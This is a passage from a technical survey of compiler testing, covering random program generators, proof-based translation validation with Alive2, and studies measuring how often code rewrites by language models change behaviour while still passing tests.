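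In eleven months, Orion exposed 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 of which made the compiler produce wrong code. The results provide little evidence about the method's supposed advantage, that it can start from real software, because 191 of the researchers' 195 bug reports came from variants of Csmith programs. Variants of real projects revealed many inconsistencies, but they were so hard to shrink that the researchers reported only one of the bugs.

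Later tools in the family added code to the parts that never run. Sun, Le and Su then changed code that does run, in *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the family had found more than 1,600 bugs by 2019, about 550 of them miscompilations.

### Aiming at particular optimizations

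Every generator eventually stops finding many new bugs in a given compiler. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, point out that the compiler can still have bugs, since other tools kept finding them after Csmith had slowed down. Each generator produces programs with patterns that leave some parts of the compiler untested. For example, Csmith adds safety checks, and if a program calls a checking function for each addition, an optimization that looks for two additions in a row may never run.

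YARPGen avoids undefined behaviour by calculating the value of every expression as it writes the program. This works because its standard programs have no loops and it chooses all the starting values. When an operation would be undefined, it substitutes a similar one. If a is 2,000,000,000 and b is 500,000,000, then a + b overflows a signed 32-bit integer, so YARPGen writes a − b. It replaces a division by zero with a multiplication. The researchers tried all the replacements on every combination of 4-bit values and proved some of them correct for 32 and 64 bits.

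If the starting values were all available to the compiler, it could calculate the answer during compilation and discard the code that computes it. To prevent this, YARPGen puts the values in a separate file, which is compiled separately.

YARPGen also adjusts its random choices to suit known optimizations. Many optimizations apply only to clusters of related operations, so YARPGen generates some regions with only bitwise operations, or only additions and subtractions. It repeats earlier subexpressions, because compilers try to calculate each one only once. It favours small constants and constants with long runs of zeros or ones, much as Maxwell did when testing cryptographic arithmetic. It also varies the probabilities between programs, so 85% of the variables may have the type char in one program and only 3% in the next.

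To see whether these policies helped, the researchers ran YARPGen for 72 hours with them and 72 hours without, looking for nine known crashes in LLVM. It found four of the nine only with the policies. With the policies on, it triggered three of the other five more often and two less often. Nine bugs are a small sample, and the researchers had already dropped 13 others that were too rare to trigger in the time available. They also counted how often each optimization ran. The policies raised the average count by about 20% in LLVM and 40% in GCC, but many individual optimizations ran less often, so it makes sense to turn the policies off for some of the tests.

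In two years, YARPGen found 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's C++ compiler. The programs it generated had no loops, which was a serious gap because compilers optimize loops heavily. In *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr describe a rewritten version that generates loops and has found another 122 bugs.

### Language models as authors of tests

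Language models can write varied and realistic C, but early attempts to use them for compiler testing found few serious bugs. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, report that only 37% of the programs from one such tool, Fuzz4All, were valid. The programs averaged 18 lines, and the tool could produce only about 16,000 valid ones a day, whereas Csmith can generate around a million overnight. Invalid programs can crash a compiler but cannot reveal miscompilations, and Fuzz4All found none in C compilers.

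Ni and Li's tool, LegoFuzz, uses the model only before testing begins. GPT-4o mini rewrote functions from 146 open-source projects so that each stood alone and took only numbers, or pointers to numbers, as input. The tool ran the functions on random inputs, kept the inputs that caused no undefined behaviour, and recorded the values each function computed. The process left 553,246 functions and cost $394.

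LegoFuzz then joins the functions without calling the model again. Suppose one function contains the test x > 10, and another, b, returns 10 when its input is 5. The tool can change the test to x > b(5). The program still does the same thing, but the compiler now has to analyse the two functions together. After many such steps, a program can be tens of thousands of lines long. The separate functions exposed no bugs, but the combined programs led to 66 bug reports for GCC and LLVM. Of these, 58 described new bugs, including one that had been in GCC since at least 2006.

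| Tool | GCC bugs | LLVM bugs | Miscompilations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith (2011) | 79 | 202 | 95 (34%) |
| Orion (2014) | 79 | 68 | 95 (65%) |
| YARPGen (2020) | 83 | 62 | 60 (41%) |
| LegoFuzz (2025) | 23 | 43 | 30 (45%) |

These figures cannot be used to rank the tools, because the testing campaigns differed in length and each later tool tested compilers whose developers had already fixed the bugs that earlier tools found.

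A model can also write the generator itself. In January 2026, Justin Lebar, a compiler engineer, spent a few weeks writing one for LLVM with OpenAI's Codex and found five bugs. In May he tried again with newer models on ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level compiler for graphics processors. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026), he says he never looked at a line of the generator's code. Within three days he had 40 programs that ptxas compiled wrongly, and a week later about 80, although some probably shared a cause. He could not fix ptxas, so after each bug the model altered the generator to avoid finding the same one again, a job that people had found too tedious to do well.

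Lebar then had Claude agents read LLVM's source code and look for mistakes without running any tests. They reported a bug every four minutes in the part for AMD's graphics processors, and almost two a minute in the part for x86, at a cost of over $10,000 in a few hours. Some reports were wrong, and the bugs were less severe on average than those from random tests, which each came with a program that demonstrably failed. But one of the first 30 or so he checked was alarming, because LLVM could split an indivisible write to memory in two, which might in rare cases corrupt data. The bug would have been very hard to find with random tests. Lebar concluded that, with enough money, he would skip the random tests. A team that has to prove each bug to someone else might prefer to keep them.

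Random programs can also test a compiler that a model wrote. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) describes a compiler that a team at Anthropic produced with Claude Opus 4.6 for over $20,000 in usage fees. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, but it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026), whose research group wrote both generators, shortened the failing programs and gave them to Codex, with GCC and LLVM as references and no other guidance.

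After Codex had fixed 11 bugs, about 200,000 programs from each generator produced no miscompilation. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about one in 67,000 for programs of each kind. This bound doesn't cover features that the generators never use, such as strings. One of the 11 bugs was a guard that was too wide, which let the compiler use a fast division method meant for numbers that fit in a signed 32-bit integer on unsigned numbers that were too large. Codex went badly wrong only once, when a shortened program contained undefined behaviour and there was no real bug to fix.

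### Do these bugs matter?

DIGITAL's engineers did not welcome McKeeman's reports. "Nobody would do that" was a typical response to a random program, and a team with a backlog of customer complaints had no use for more bug reports. McKeeman thought these objections were reasonable, and recommended the method for software with few known bugs, where a new bug is worth investigating.

Ordinary programmers also run into some of the compiler bugs that random programs expose. Yang and colleagues counted eight cases in which a developer marked someone else's wrong-code report as a duplicate of one of the team's own. A GCC bug that Orion found also broke the video player mplayer. About 10% of the LLVM bugs that YARPGen found also affected projects such as SQLite, Chromium and LibreOffice, but only one of the 83 GCC bugs it found did. Developers fixed most of the bugs, and GCC's developers marked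 25 of those found by Csmith as serious enough to delay a release.

Marcozzi and colleagues measured the effect more directly, using 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. For each bug, they compiled 309 Debian Linux packages with the compiler from just before and just after the fix, and compared the compiled code. Where it differed, they ran the package's tests.

| Who or what found the bugs | Bugs | Bugs that changed at least one package | Test failures |
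|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing tools | 27 | 12 | 1 |
| Compiler users | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Alive, a tool that checks small rewrites by proof | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Compiler bugs found with random programs were thus at least as likely to affect other software as the ones users had reported. But neither kind did much harm, since most of the bugs that changed any package altered fewer than one function in a thousand. The researchers examined some of the changes by hand and found that they would make the program misbehave only in very unusual circumstances, if at all. A test with SQLite found one more failure, caused by a miscompiled test program and not by the database.

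The study also weakens the argument that bugs matter because developers give them high priority. Bugs that LLVM's developers had labelled as release blockers changed fewer packages than less urgent bugs did, although the sample had only four release blockers.

The study may have missed some of the harm. A package's tests try only some of its inputs, and the researchers did not consider security, where an attacker might deliberately look for the unusual circumstances that trigger a bug. The comparison with user-found bugs also leaves out the programs in which users first noticed them. Each of those bugs had therefore damaged at least one real program before the study began, which is not true of every bug found by random testing.

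The objection seems largely right about any single bug when a mature compiler is used on ordinary software. It is weaker for unusual code. Yang and colleagues argue that people who write operating-system kernels or embedded software, or who generate code automatically, encounter compiler bugs quite often. The objection is weakest for a new compiler, which can get even simple programs wrong. One program that Claude's compiler got wrong did little more than divide an unsigned number by 3.

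## Proving compiler rewrites correct with Alive2

Running a random program tests an optimization only on the values that arise in that run, so a faulty optimization passes if it handles those values correctly. For small pieces of code, a solver can do a stronger check by searching all possible inputs at once for one on which the new code does something the old code did not allow. If no such input exists, the solver can prove it.

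Translation validation means checking one output of a compiler against its input, instead of proving the whole compiler correct. LLVM had about 2.6 million lines of C++ in 2021, and Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) considered it impractical to prove all of it correct. Their tool, Alive2, compares a function before and after an optimization and tries to prove that the change was allowed. It does not need information about how LLVM produced the new version.

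### One rewrite in full

Compilers built on LLVM, including ones for C, Rust and Swift, first translate a program into LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), a simple language between source code and processor instructions. Many of LLVM's optimizations work on this IR. Some are peephole rewrites, which replace a short sequence of instructions with a more efficient one.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, describe a rewrite that LLVM lacked until someone reported the omission. The original code shifts the number 4 right by x places and keeps the lowest bit. The replacement tests whether x equals 2:

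```llvm
define i1 @old(i8 %x) {
  %shifted = lshr i8 4, %x
  %lowest = trunc i8 %shifted to i1
  ret i1 %lowest
}

define i1 @new(i8 %x) {
  %is_two = icmp eq i8 %x, 2
  ret i1 %is_two
}
```

Here i8 means an 8-bit integer and i1 a single bit. The instruction lshr shifts right and fills the empty places with zeros, trunc keeps only the lowest bits, and icmp eq tests for equality. For x from 0 to 7, the two functions agree:

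| x | 4 shifted right by x, in binary | Lowest bit | x equals 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 7 | 000 | 0 | 0 |

The other 248 values of x shift an 8-bit number by eight places or more. x86 and ARM processors treat these oversized shifts differently, and LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour explains that choosing one processor's rule would slow down code for the other. LLVM instead makes the result poison, a value that marks a result the program should not rely on. The language reference described the result only as "undefined" until LLVM's *Make it clear shifts yield poison when shift amount >= bitwidth* (2017) changed the wording.

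When x is 8 or more, the original code yields poison, so the new code may return any value. It returns 0, which makes the rewrite valid.

The reverse rewrite is not correct. Suppose the program tests whether x equals 2, and the compiler replaces the test with the shift. When x is 8, the program should get 0 but now gets poison. If it then branches on the result, its behaviour is undefined.

### Refinement

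Equivalence is therefore the wrong rule for compilers. The right one is refinement, a one-way relation in which new code may do only what the old code allowed. For functions that return a single value, as these do, the new code refines the old if, for every input x,

old(x) is poison, or new(x) = old(x).

When the old code never yields poison or has any other undefined behaviour, refinement is ordinary equality. If every optimization in a series refines the code it receives, the final program refines the original, so a validator can check each step separately.

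Poison is milder than the undefined behaviour of a division by zero, so it gives the compiler more freedom. For example, if a function returns 3/v when c is true and 0 otherwise, the compiler cannot do the division before testing c, because the new version would divide by zero when c is false and v is zero, whereas the original returns 0. The compiler could move a shift before the test, because a poison value has no effect if the program never uses it. Most instructions that use a poison value produce poison, much as arithmetic on a NaN produces a NaN.

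LLVM has another such value, undef, which can be any value and may differ each time the program reads it. Replacing x × 2 with x + x is therefore wrong. The product is always even, but if x is undef, the two reads of x in the sum may give different values and an odd result. LLVM now discourages undef, but optimizations still have to allow for it.

### From two functions to a verdict

Alive2 checks a change in five steps:

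1. Read the two functions, called the source and the target.
2. Unroll any loops, by copying their bodies a fixed number of times.
3. Turn each function into logical formulas. For every intermediate value, these describe both the value and whether it is poison.
4. Ask Z3, an SMT solver, whether any input breaks refinement. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over integers, bit patterns and similar data can be satisfied.
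5. Report a proof, a counterexample or no verdict.

For the shift, the solver looks for an x such that

x < 8, and the lowest bit of (4 shifted right by x) differs from the result of "x equals 2".

The table shows that there is no such x, so the rewrite is correct. (If x is itself poison, both functions return poison, which is also allowed.) For the reverse rewrite, the old code always has a defined result, so the solver looks for an x where

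x ≥ 8, or the two results differ.

This time x = 8 is a solution, and Alive2 reports it as a counterexample.

A tester could have tried all 256 values of x, but not every input of a function of two 64-bit numbers. A solver works on the formula and can rule out huge groups of inputs at once. It could find a bug like OpenSSL's squaring bug even though very few inputs trigger it, but the formula might take too long to solve.

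In practice, Alive2 splits the check into several smaller queries, such as whether the target is poison only where the source is, and whether both leave memory in a compatible state. These queries are easier to solve and make the error messages more specific. A counterexample lists the inputs and the intermediate values in both functions, so a programmer can follow the calculation to the point where it goes wrong.

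Alive2 gives no verdict when the solver runs out of time or memory, or when the code uses an unsupported feature. It replaces many unsupported operations with one that might do anything. If a counterexample depends on what that operation does, Alive2 lists the feature instead of reporting a bug. Lopes and colleagues accepted missing some bugs this way to avoid false alarms.

### Loops

Unrolling can miss errors that appear only after many iterations, as the summing functions show. With a bound of 64, Alive2 copies the loop in f 64 times and leaves out every input that needs more iterations. It therefore compares f and g only for n up to about 64, where the formula is right, and reports that replacing the loop seems to be correct. The formula first gives a wrong answer at n = 65,536, when the loop runs 65,536 times, so Alive2 misses the overflow with any lower bound.

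Raising the bound that far is unrealistic. Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation*, say that the formulas can become too large to solve even with bounds below five. A programmer could instead check an 8-bit version of the functions, where g first fails at n = 16 and a bound of 20 would expose the failure. Another option is to compare g with a reference that has no loop, such as the repaired formula that halves whichever of n and n + 1 is even. A short, separate proof by induction would then have to show that the repaired formula matches the loop.

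Lopes and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tried Alive2 on 36 LLVM bugs reported by others. Alive2 detected 29 of them. It missed one bug in a loop that needed about 2¹⁶ iterations, one that involved an infinite loop, and five others because it assumed that a called function never changes its caller's local variables.

On LLVM's own tests, Alive2 could prove fewer functions correct as the bound rose, because the solver ran out of time or memory more often. But some optimizations need a high bound. If LLVM combines 32 iterations of a loop into one, the bound has to be 64 to cover just two iterations of the new loop.

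Jelvani and colleagues changed Alive2 to accept a separate bound for each loop. In their example, an inner loop wrongly stops doing its work after two iterations. To detect this, Alive2 has to unroll the inner loop three times but the outer loop only once. That makes three copies of the inner loop's body, whereas a bound of three on both loops makes nine. They tested the method on a set of loops designed for testing compilers and on four real programs. Alive2's coverage improved on the set of loops, but the gains were limited on two of the programs, and there were none on the other two.

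### Bugs in tests that passed

LLVM's test suite contained about 36,000 functions for testing IR optimizations, and the tests seldom failed. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on the same functions and found 121 apparent violations of refinement. Fifteen of these came from faults in Alive2 or from tests that were supposed to fail. The team reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by the time the paper appeared.

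The tests had missed these bugs because their oracles were weak. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give the example of a test for an optimization that turns a division into a shift, which might check only that the optimized code contains a shift. Alive2 checks whether the optimized code means the same thing as the original for every input.

One of the bugs would have been hard to find by running programs. The original code added four signed 8-bit numbers in order, a + b + c + d, with a flag on each addition that makes the result poison if it overflows. LLVM replaced this with a faster version that computed a + c and b + d at the same time and then added the two results. If a and c are 100 and b and d are −100, the original's running totals are 0, 100 and 0, which all fit. But in the new version a + c is 200, which is above the limit of 127, so the result is poison. On an ordinary processor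 the two overflows would cancel and the program would still print 0, but a later optimization may assume, because of the flag, that no overflow occurs. The fix was to remove the flag from the new additions.

Other bugs arose because LLVM's developers had not agreed on what their own language meant. The select instruction picks one of two values based on a condition, and the language reference did not make clear how it handles poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible rules and found that different parts of LLVM followed different ones, which had caused LLVM to miscompile real programs. No tool could determine which rule was right, so the developers had to choose one and then correct the reference and the code. The work on Alive2 led to eight patches to the language reference.

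The researchers also checked the optimizations that LLVM performed while compiling five programs:

| Program | Changed functions checked | Proved correct | Violations | Out of time or memory | Unsupported feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 2,200 | 333 | 10 | 735 | 1,125 |
| gzip | 2,600 | 884 | 4 | 965 | 754 |
| oggenc | 1,800 | 440 | 4 | 660 | 663 |
| ph7 | 5,600 | 1,393 | 28 | 1,372 | 2,755 |
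| SQLite | 12,200 | 2,314 | 38 | 2,202 | 7,543 |

Alive2 proved only about 22% of the changes correct. Raising the solver's time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. Most of the violations came from LLVM replacing "if x then y, else false" with "x and y". When x is false and y is poison, the original gives false but the replacement gives poison.

The bugs found with Alive, Alive2's predecessor, caused no test failures in the Linux packages that Marcozzi and colleagues compiled. But LLVM's developers want each optimization to be safe in combination with all the others, including future ones.

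### Every function of three instructions

*Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, by Lopes and Regehr, describes a generator that gives a validator code to check. It produces every possible IR function up to a certain size, excluding some features. With three instructions and integers of 2 and 4 bits, and without branches, memory or floating point, it produced about 44.8 million functions. Lopes and Regehr ran these through seven configurations of LLVM's optimizer on 4,000 processor cores and checked the results with Alive.

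Unlike Csmith, the generator doesn't have to avoid undefined behaviour, because refinement already defines what a compiler may do with it. The generator also covers patterns that Clang never produces, so no C program could test them. Other compilers built on LLVM might still produce these patterns.

The search found six bugs that LLVM's developers could fix. In the most common kind, an optimization changed the code but kept a flag, such as the one for overflow, that was no longer justified. The search also exposed conflicts in LLVM's rules for undefined behaviour that no single fix could resolve. It took a lot of computing to find six bugs, but each failing example was tiny and needed no shrinking. Going much further is difficult because, as Regehr expected, functions of four instructions might take up many terabytes, though he also guessed that most optimizations need only three or four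 instructions to trigger them.

### Checking the machine code

Alive2 compares IR with IR, so it cannot detect a mistake in the backend, the part of LLVM that turns IR into instructions for a particular processor. Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025), in *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, extended the method to AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use. Their tool, arm-tv, works in four steps:

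1. Compile an IR function to AArch64 instructions.
2. Translate those instructions back into IR.
3. Simplify the result with LLVM's optimizer.
4. Use a modified Alive2 to check that it refines the original function.

Translating AArch64 code back to IR is hard because refinement often fails in that direction. When an AArch64 processor is told to shift a 64-bit number by 100 places, it shifts by 36, the remainder of 100 divided by 64. The same shift in IR yields poison. The tool therefore has to add instructions that reduce the shift amount first, or it would report bugs that don't exist.

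One bug it found involved replacing one element in a list of 16 bytes in memory. IR makes the whole list poison if the index is 16 or more. The backend had turned the operation into one instruction that wrote a byte at the list's address plus the index. With an index of 20, this instruction would overwrite memory outside the list, which an attacker might be able to exploit. Poison lets the compiler put any values in the list but does not let it damage anything else. The corrected code keeps only the lowest four bits of the index, so an index of 20 changes element 4. The resulting list is useless, but refinement allows it. Comparing outputs would have exposed the bug only if a test had used an index of 16 or more and the damage had been detected.

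Between April 2022 and July 2025, Berger and colleagues found 45 miscompilation bugs this way, of which 39 have been fixed. Most came from running arm-tv on functions supplied by random generators, including YARPGen, and checking each function for all inputs. The tool found no miscompilations in SPEC CPU 2017, a collection of realistic programs, but 40% of its checks there timed out, even with a ten-minute limit. Only 3.1% timed out on LLVM's own test functions, which are mostly smaller.

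### Proofs in everyday use

LLVM's developers now use these proofs routinely. In the *InstCombine contributor guide*, they ask for at least one Alive2 proof with each proposed change to InstCombine, the component that performs many of the peephole rewrites. Berger and colleagues counted more than 900 reports in LLVM's issue tracker that link to the online version of Alive2. Xu and colleagues use Alive2 to judge rewrites written by AI coding agents.

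According to the guide, proofs should be as general as possible. Suppose a contributor wants to replace the signed comparison "x / C < x" with "x > 0", where C is a constant. A proof with C = 123 succeeds, but the rewrite is wrong for C = 1, because x / 1 is never less than x. The contributor should make C a variable, let the solver find the exception, and then add the condition that C is not 1. This condition is the rewrite's guard, and the proof fails if the guard allows any value of C for which the rewrite is wrong.

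However, the proof does not cover the C++ code that performs the rewrite. A programmer can prove the rule for every C except 1 and then forget to check for 1 in the code. The guide therefore also requires tests, including some that each break exactly one of the rewrite's conditions and check that LLVM does not apply the rewrite.

A condition that is too narrow can also make a proof misleading. One sample in the guide is meant to restrict a proof to values of x that are powers of two. It counts the 1 bits in x, but then compares x with 1 instead of the count. A contributor who copied it would prove the rewrite only for x = 1.

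When a proof takes too long, the guide suggests using smaller integers or an option that ignores undef inputs. Both weaken the result. For example, a rule that holds for 8-bit integers may fail for 64-bit ones. If nothing works, contributors may submit the unfinished proof.

### What the proof rests on

A proof from Alive2 is only as reliable as the software behind it, which includes about 23,000 lines of C++, the parts of LLVM that read IR, and Z3. While building Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3 that could make it give a wrong answer. When a check succeeds, Alive2 prints only that the transformation "seems to be correct".

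The formal description of the language can also be wrong. Berger and colleagues wrote one description of about 1,400 AArch64 instructions by hand and derived another from ARM's own machine-readable specification. Testing revealed many bugs in the handwritten description and very few in the derived one. Arm-tv also reported a miscompilation because two parts of LLVM followed different rules for how a function receives a one-bit argument. LLVM's developers decided that the flagged code was correct, so Berger and colleagues had to change arm-tv.

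Alive2 also checks only one function at a time, so it cannot validate an optimization that moves code between functions. Floating-point arithmetic, division of wide integers and complicated uses of memory often take the solver too long. Neither Alive2 nor arm-tv can check how threads interact. Testing is still the practical method for large functions, loops with many iterations and whole programs.

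### Testing first, proving afterwards

Tests are much faster than proofs, so it makes sense to use them to reject bad code before calling a solver. STOKE, a tool that searches for faster versions of short pieces of x86 machine code, works this way. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, found that their solver could check fewer than 100 candidates a second, far too few for a search that makes random changes and has to try enormous numbers of them. STOKE therefore tests every candidate and calls the solver only for the promising ones:

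1. Run the candidate and the original on a set of test inputs and count the bits on which their outputs differ.
2. Combine this count with an estimate of the candidate's speed to get a score. Keep a change that improves the score, and sometimes keep one that makes it worse, so that the search does not get stuck.
3. When a promising candidate passes every test, ask the solver whether it matches the original on all inputs.
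4. If the solver finds a counterexample, add that input to the tests and continue the search.

Besides saving time, the tests show whether the search is getting closer to a correct candidate, because they measure how many bits are wrong. A solver reports only whether a candidate is right or wrong.

Adding the solver's counterexamples to the tests helps them catch errors they previously missed. Suppose the original is the repaired summing formula, the allowed inputs run up to 92,681, and the tests are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The faulty formula g passes all four. The solver might then return n = 70,000. Once that is added to the tests, g and any other candidate that overflows there will fail in a fraction of a second. The added input is useful even if the solver later runs out of time on a different candidate, although the tests would then be the only evidence that the candidate is correct.

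Schkufza and colleagues tried STOKE on a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a kind of code whose hand-optimized versions have contained rare carry bugs. Starting from unoptimized code, STOKE found a version that was 1.6 times as fast as the best code GCC produced and slightly faster than the assembly written by experts. The solver verified that this version was equivalent to the original.

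## How often AI-written rewrites pass tests but change behaviour

STOKE's users know they need a proof because it changes code at random. Code from a language model looks deliberate, though, and people often check it only with a fixed list of tests. Researchers can measure how much such tests miss by comparing the model's code with a reference on many more inputs.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) added tests to HumanEval, a set of programming exercises that each came with about ten tests and a correct solution. The paper's tool, EvalPlus, generated new inputs and ran the correct solution on them to get the expected outputs, which raised the average to 764 tests per exercise. The largest drop in success rate among the 26 models tested was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. One exercise asks for the elements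 that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then put them in a set, which does not preserve order. It passed the original tests because Python happened to return the elements in order, but when the shared elements are 1, 6 and 8, it returns 8 first.

### Rewrites of short Python programs

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) tested six models on rewriting working code: CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5, Olmo-3 and GPT-4o. They took 364 programs from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, a dataset of longer programs. Each model rewrote every program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, with instructions to return it unchanged if no safe rewrite was possible. They dropped rewrites that failed to compile or timed out, which left 3,538 of the original 4,368.

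They ran each rewrite and its original on fuzzed inputs, 2,000 for each function in HumanEval and MBPP and 1,000 for each APPS program. They counted a rewrite as non-equivalent if even one output differed.

| Dataset | Existing tests per program | Rewrites analysed | Non-equivalent | Non-equivalent but passed the existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22%) | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25%) | 42 |
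| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32%) | 91 |
| Total | | 3,538 | 933 (26%) | 202 |

The share of rewrites that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The existing tests caught almost four-fifths of these but missed 202, or 5.7% of all the rewrites analysed. If every equivalent rewrite passed its tests, those 202 are about 7% of the rewrites that a grader with only those tests would accept.

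APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, but its tests missed about the same share of bad rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests follow the same paths through the code. Across all six models, rewrites changed behaviour about as often when the request was for speed as when it was for simplicity. On all three datasets, however, GPT-4o's rewrites changed behaviour more often when the request was for speed (20% against 9% on HumanEval).

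Most of the models were old by February 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The inputs followed constraints that GPT-4 inferred from the programs and people then checked. If a constraint was too loose, some of the mismatches came from inputs the program was never meant to handle. Dropping the timeouts probably made the rates too low, since a rewrite that hangs where the original finishes is also faulty.

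### Newer models and larger programs

Models released between June and September 2026 still change behaviour when they try to speed up code. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models 60 tasks in seven languages, from an 18-line function to a 48,000-line project. The agents had to make the code faster without changing anything its callers could observe. The researchers ran each rewrite and the original on hidden inputs and rejected the rewrite if there was any mismatch, including in exceptions, printed output or exit codes.

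| Model | Rewrites that kept the original behaviour |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% |

Half of the tasks required a translation into another language, usually a compiled one such as Rust or Go. For medium-sized packages, only 32.6% of the translations kept the original behaviour. In the other half, the agent edited the existing code, which is closer to adding a fast path. There the figure was 86.5%, so about one rewrite in seven changed the behaviour. These failures include ones that a project's own tests would have caught, so the right comparison is with Dristi and Dwyer's 26%, not their 5.7%.

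Many of the errors were in rare cases. One agent sped up some code for network addresses and passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks, but broke obscure rules about subnet masks, which mark the part of an address that identifies the network. Of the 774 rewrites that did preserve behaviour, 445 were slower than the original or not measurably faster, and one took about thirty times as long.

Testing rewrites of machine-learning code also requires a tolerance for small numerical differences. In *T2J-BENCH*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents move 63 projects from PyTorch to JAX, another library for numerical computing. They ran the results on a machine without PyTorch, because a rewrite that still called PyTorch could have matched the original perfectly. The best standard agent scored 0.676, against 0.980 for solutions the researchers had written. Many rewrites had the right structure but computed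 different numbers. The score gives partial credit for near agreement, so the share of rewrites that were wrong can't be calculated from it. When the researchers gave a Claude Opus 5 agent a tool for comparing its work with the original while it worked, its score rose from 0.649 to 0.723.

Comparing outputs can catch faulty security patches that other checks miss. A patch can remove a crash but also break a feature, so *PatchBench* (2026) checks that the patched program still behaves as expected on harmless inputs. Without its check of the program's output, patches that passed every other check would have raised the agents' success rates by 4.7 to 11.3 percentage points (9.4 for an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol).

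### Loops that passed random tests

Comparing outputs on random inputs also misses errors, some of which a solver can find. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to vectorize 149 loops, which means rewriting them so that each instruction processes several array elements. They ran the old and new code on random arrays and compared the results. On the first attempt, 72 loops passed. With up to 100 attempts per loop, 125 had at least one version that passed.

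The researchers then checked those 125 with Alive2. It proved 57 correct, which is 38.2% of the original 149, found counterexamples for 37, and could not decide the other 31. So where Alive2 could decide, 39% of the versions that had passed the random tests were wrong. Trying up to 100 versions and keeping one that passes may have contributed, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong version to pass.

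In one of the wrong versions, the original loop read from an array only when a condition held. The new code read eight elements every time and used them in an addition, which could cause undefined behaviour. Random tests missed this because undefined behaviour does not always change the output. The 57 proofs cover only a bounded number of iterations. They also assume that the arrays do not overlap and that the number of iterations fits the vector width, which usually means it is a multiple of eight.

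### Rewrites for LLVM

A compiler optimization is a rule for rewriting programs, so a mistake by an agent that adds one can affect many programs. Xu and colleagues built PeepholeBench from 19 changes that LLVM's developers had accepted since September 2025. They gave agents the original reports without the solutions and let each agent try every task three times. LLVM's tests for the 19 changes contained 270 functions, and the researchers produced another 18,673 by altering the constants, types, flags and instructions in those functions.

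A case counted as valid if Alive2 confirmed that the compiler's output refined its input and a tool for estimating processor performance did not rate the output as slower. Cases that Alive2 could not decide were excluded.

| Author of the patch | Valid cases | Cases made faster | Attempts valid on every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM's developers | 98.4% | 16.4% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 9.0% | 68% |
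| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.7% | 16.5% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 9.0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 97.5% | 8.8% | 54% |

The agents look as reliable as the developers in the first column, but it is an easy test. Xu and colleagues used only cases that the unpatched compiler already handled validly, so a patch that did nothing would have scored 100%. The last column is stricter, because one bad case is enough to fail an attempt. (It leaves out cases where the developers' own patch was invalid.)

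The first column also mixes slow code with incorrect code. The developers' patches failed on 288 cases, but none of these failures involved incorrect code. The result was slower in 287 cases, and the optimizer failed to settle on a result in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no incorrect code either. The other three models produced incorrect code in at least one attempt on four, five and seven of the 19 tasks.

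The most common failure was a correct rule that was too narrow, which occurred on 9 to 13 tasks per model. One task was the rewrite from the previous section, which replaces the lowest bit of "4 shifted right by x" with a test of whether x equals 2. The developers' patch covers every power of two, both kinds of right shift, and constants such as 15, where the test becomes "x is less than 4". An agent using Codex handled only powers of two and one kind of shift, so some code stayed slow.

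*Understanding Agent-Based Patching of Compiler Missed Optimizations* (Guan, Wang and Li, 2026) found the same tendency in 43 other LLVM tasks, using models that included GPT-5.5. For example, if a report used the constant 10, a patch might work only for 10. Telling the agents to generalize helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Giving them examples of how LLVM's developers had generalized earlier rules helped more.

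LLVM's own tests also rejected some good patches. They compare the compiler's output with the text the developers expected, so a different but equally valid result fails. In one test, a function adds eight copies of a single bit and keeps only the lowest bit of the sum, which is always 0. Some agents' patches made the compiler reduce the function to one that immediately returns 0. The test rejected this because its expected output was a longer calculation that counts the bits. Xu and colleagues proposed a fix to LLVM, and its developers accepted it.

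### Bug fixes with a known solution

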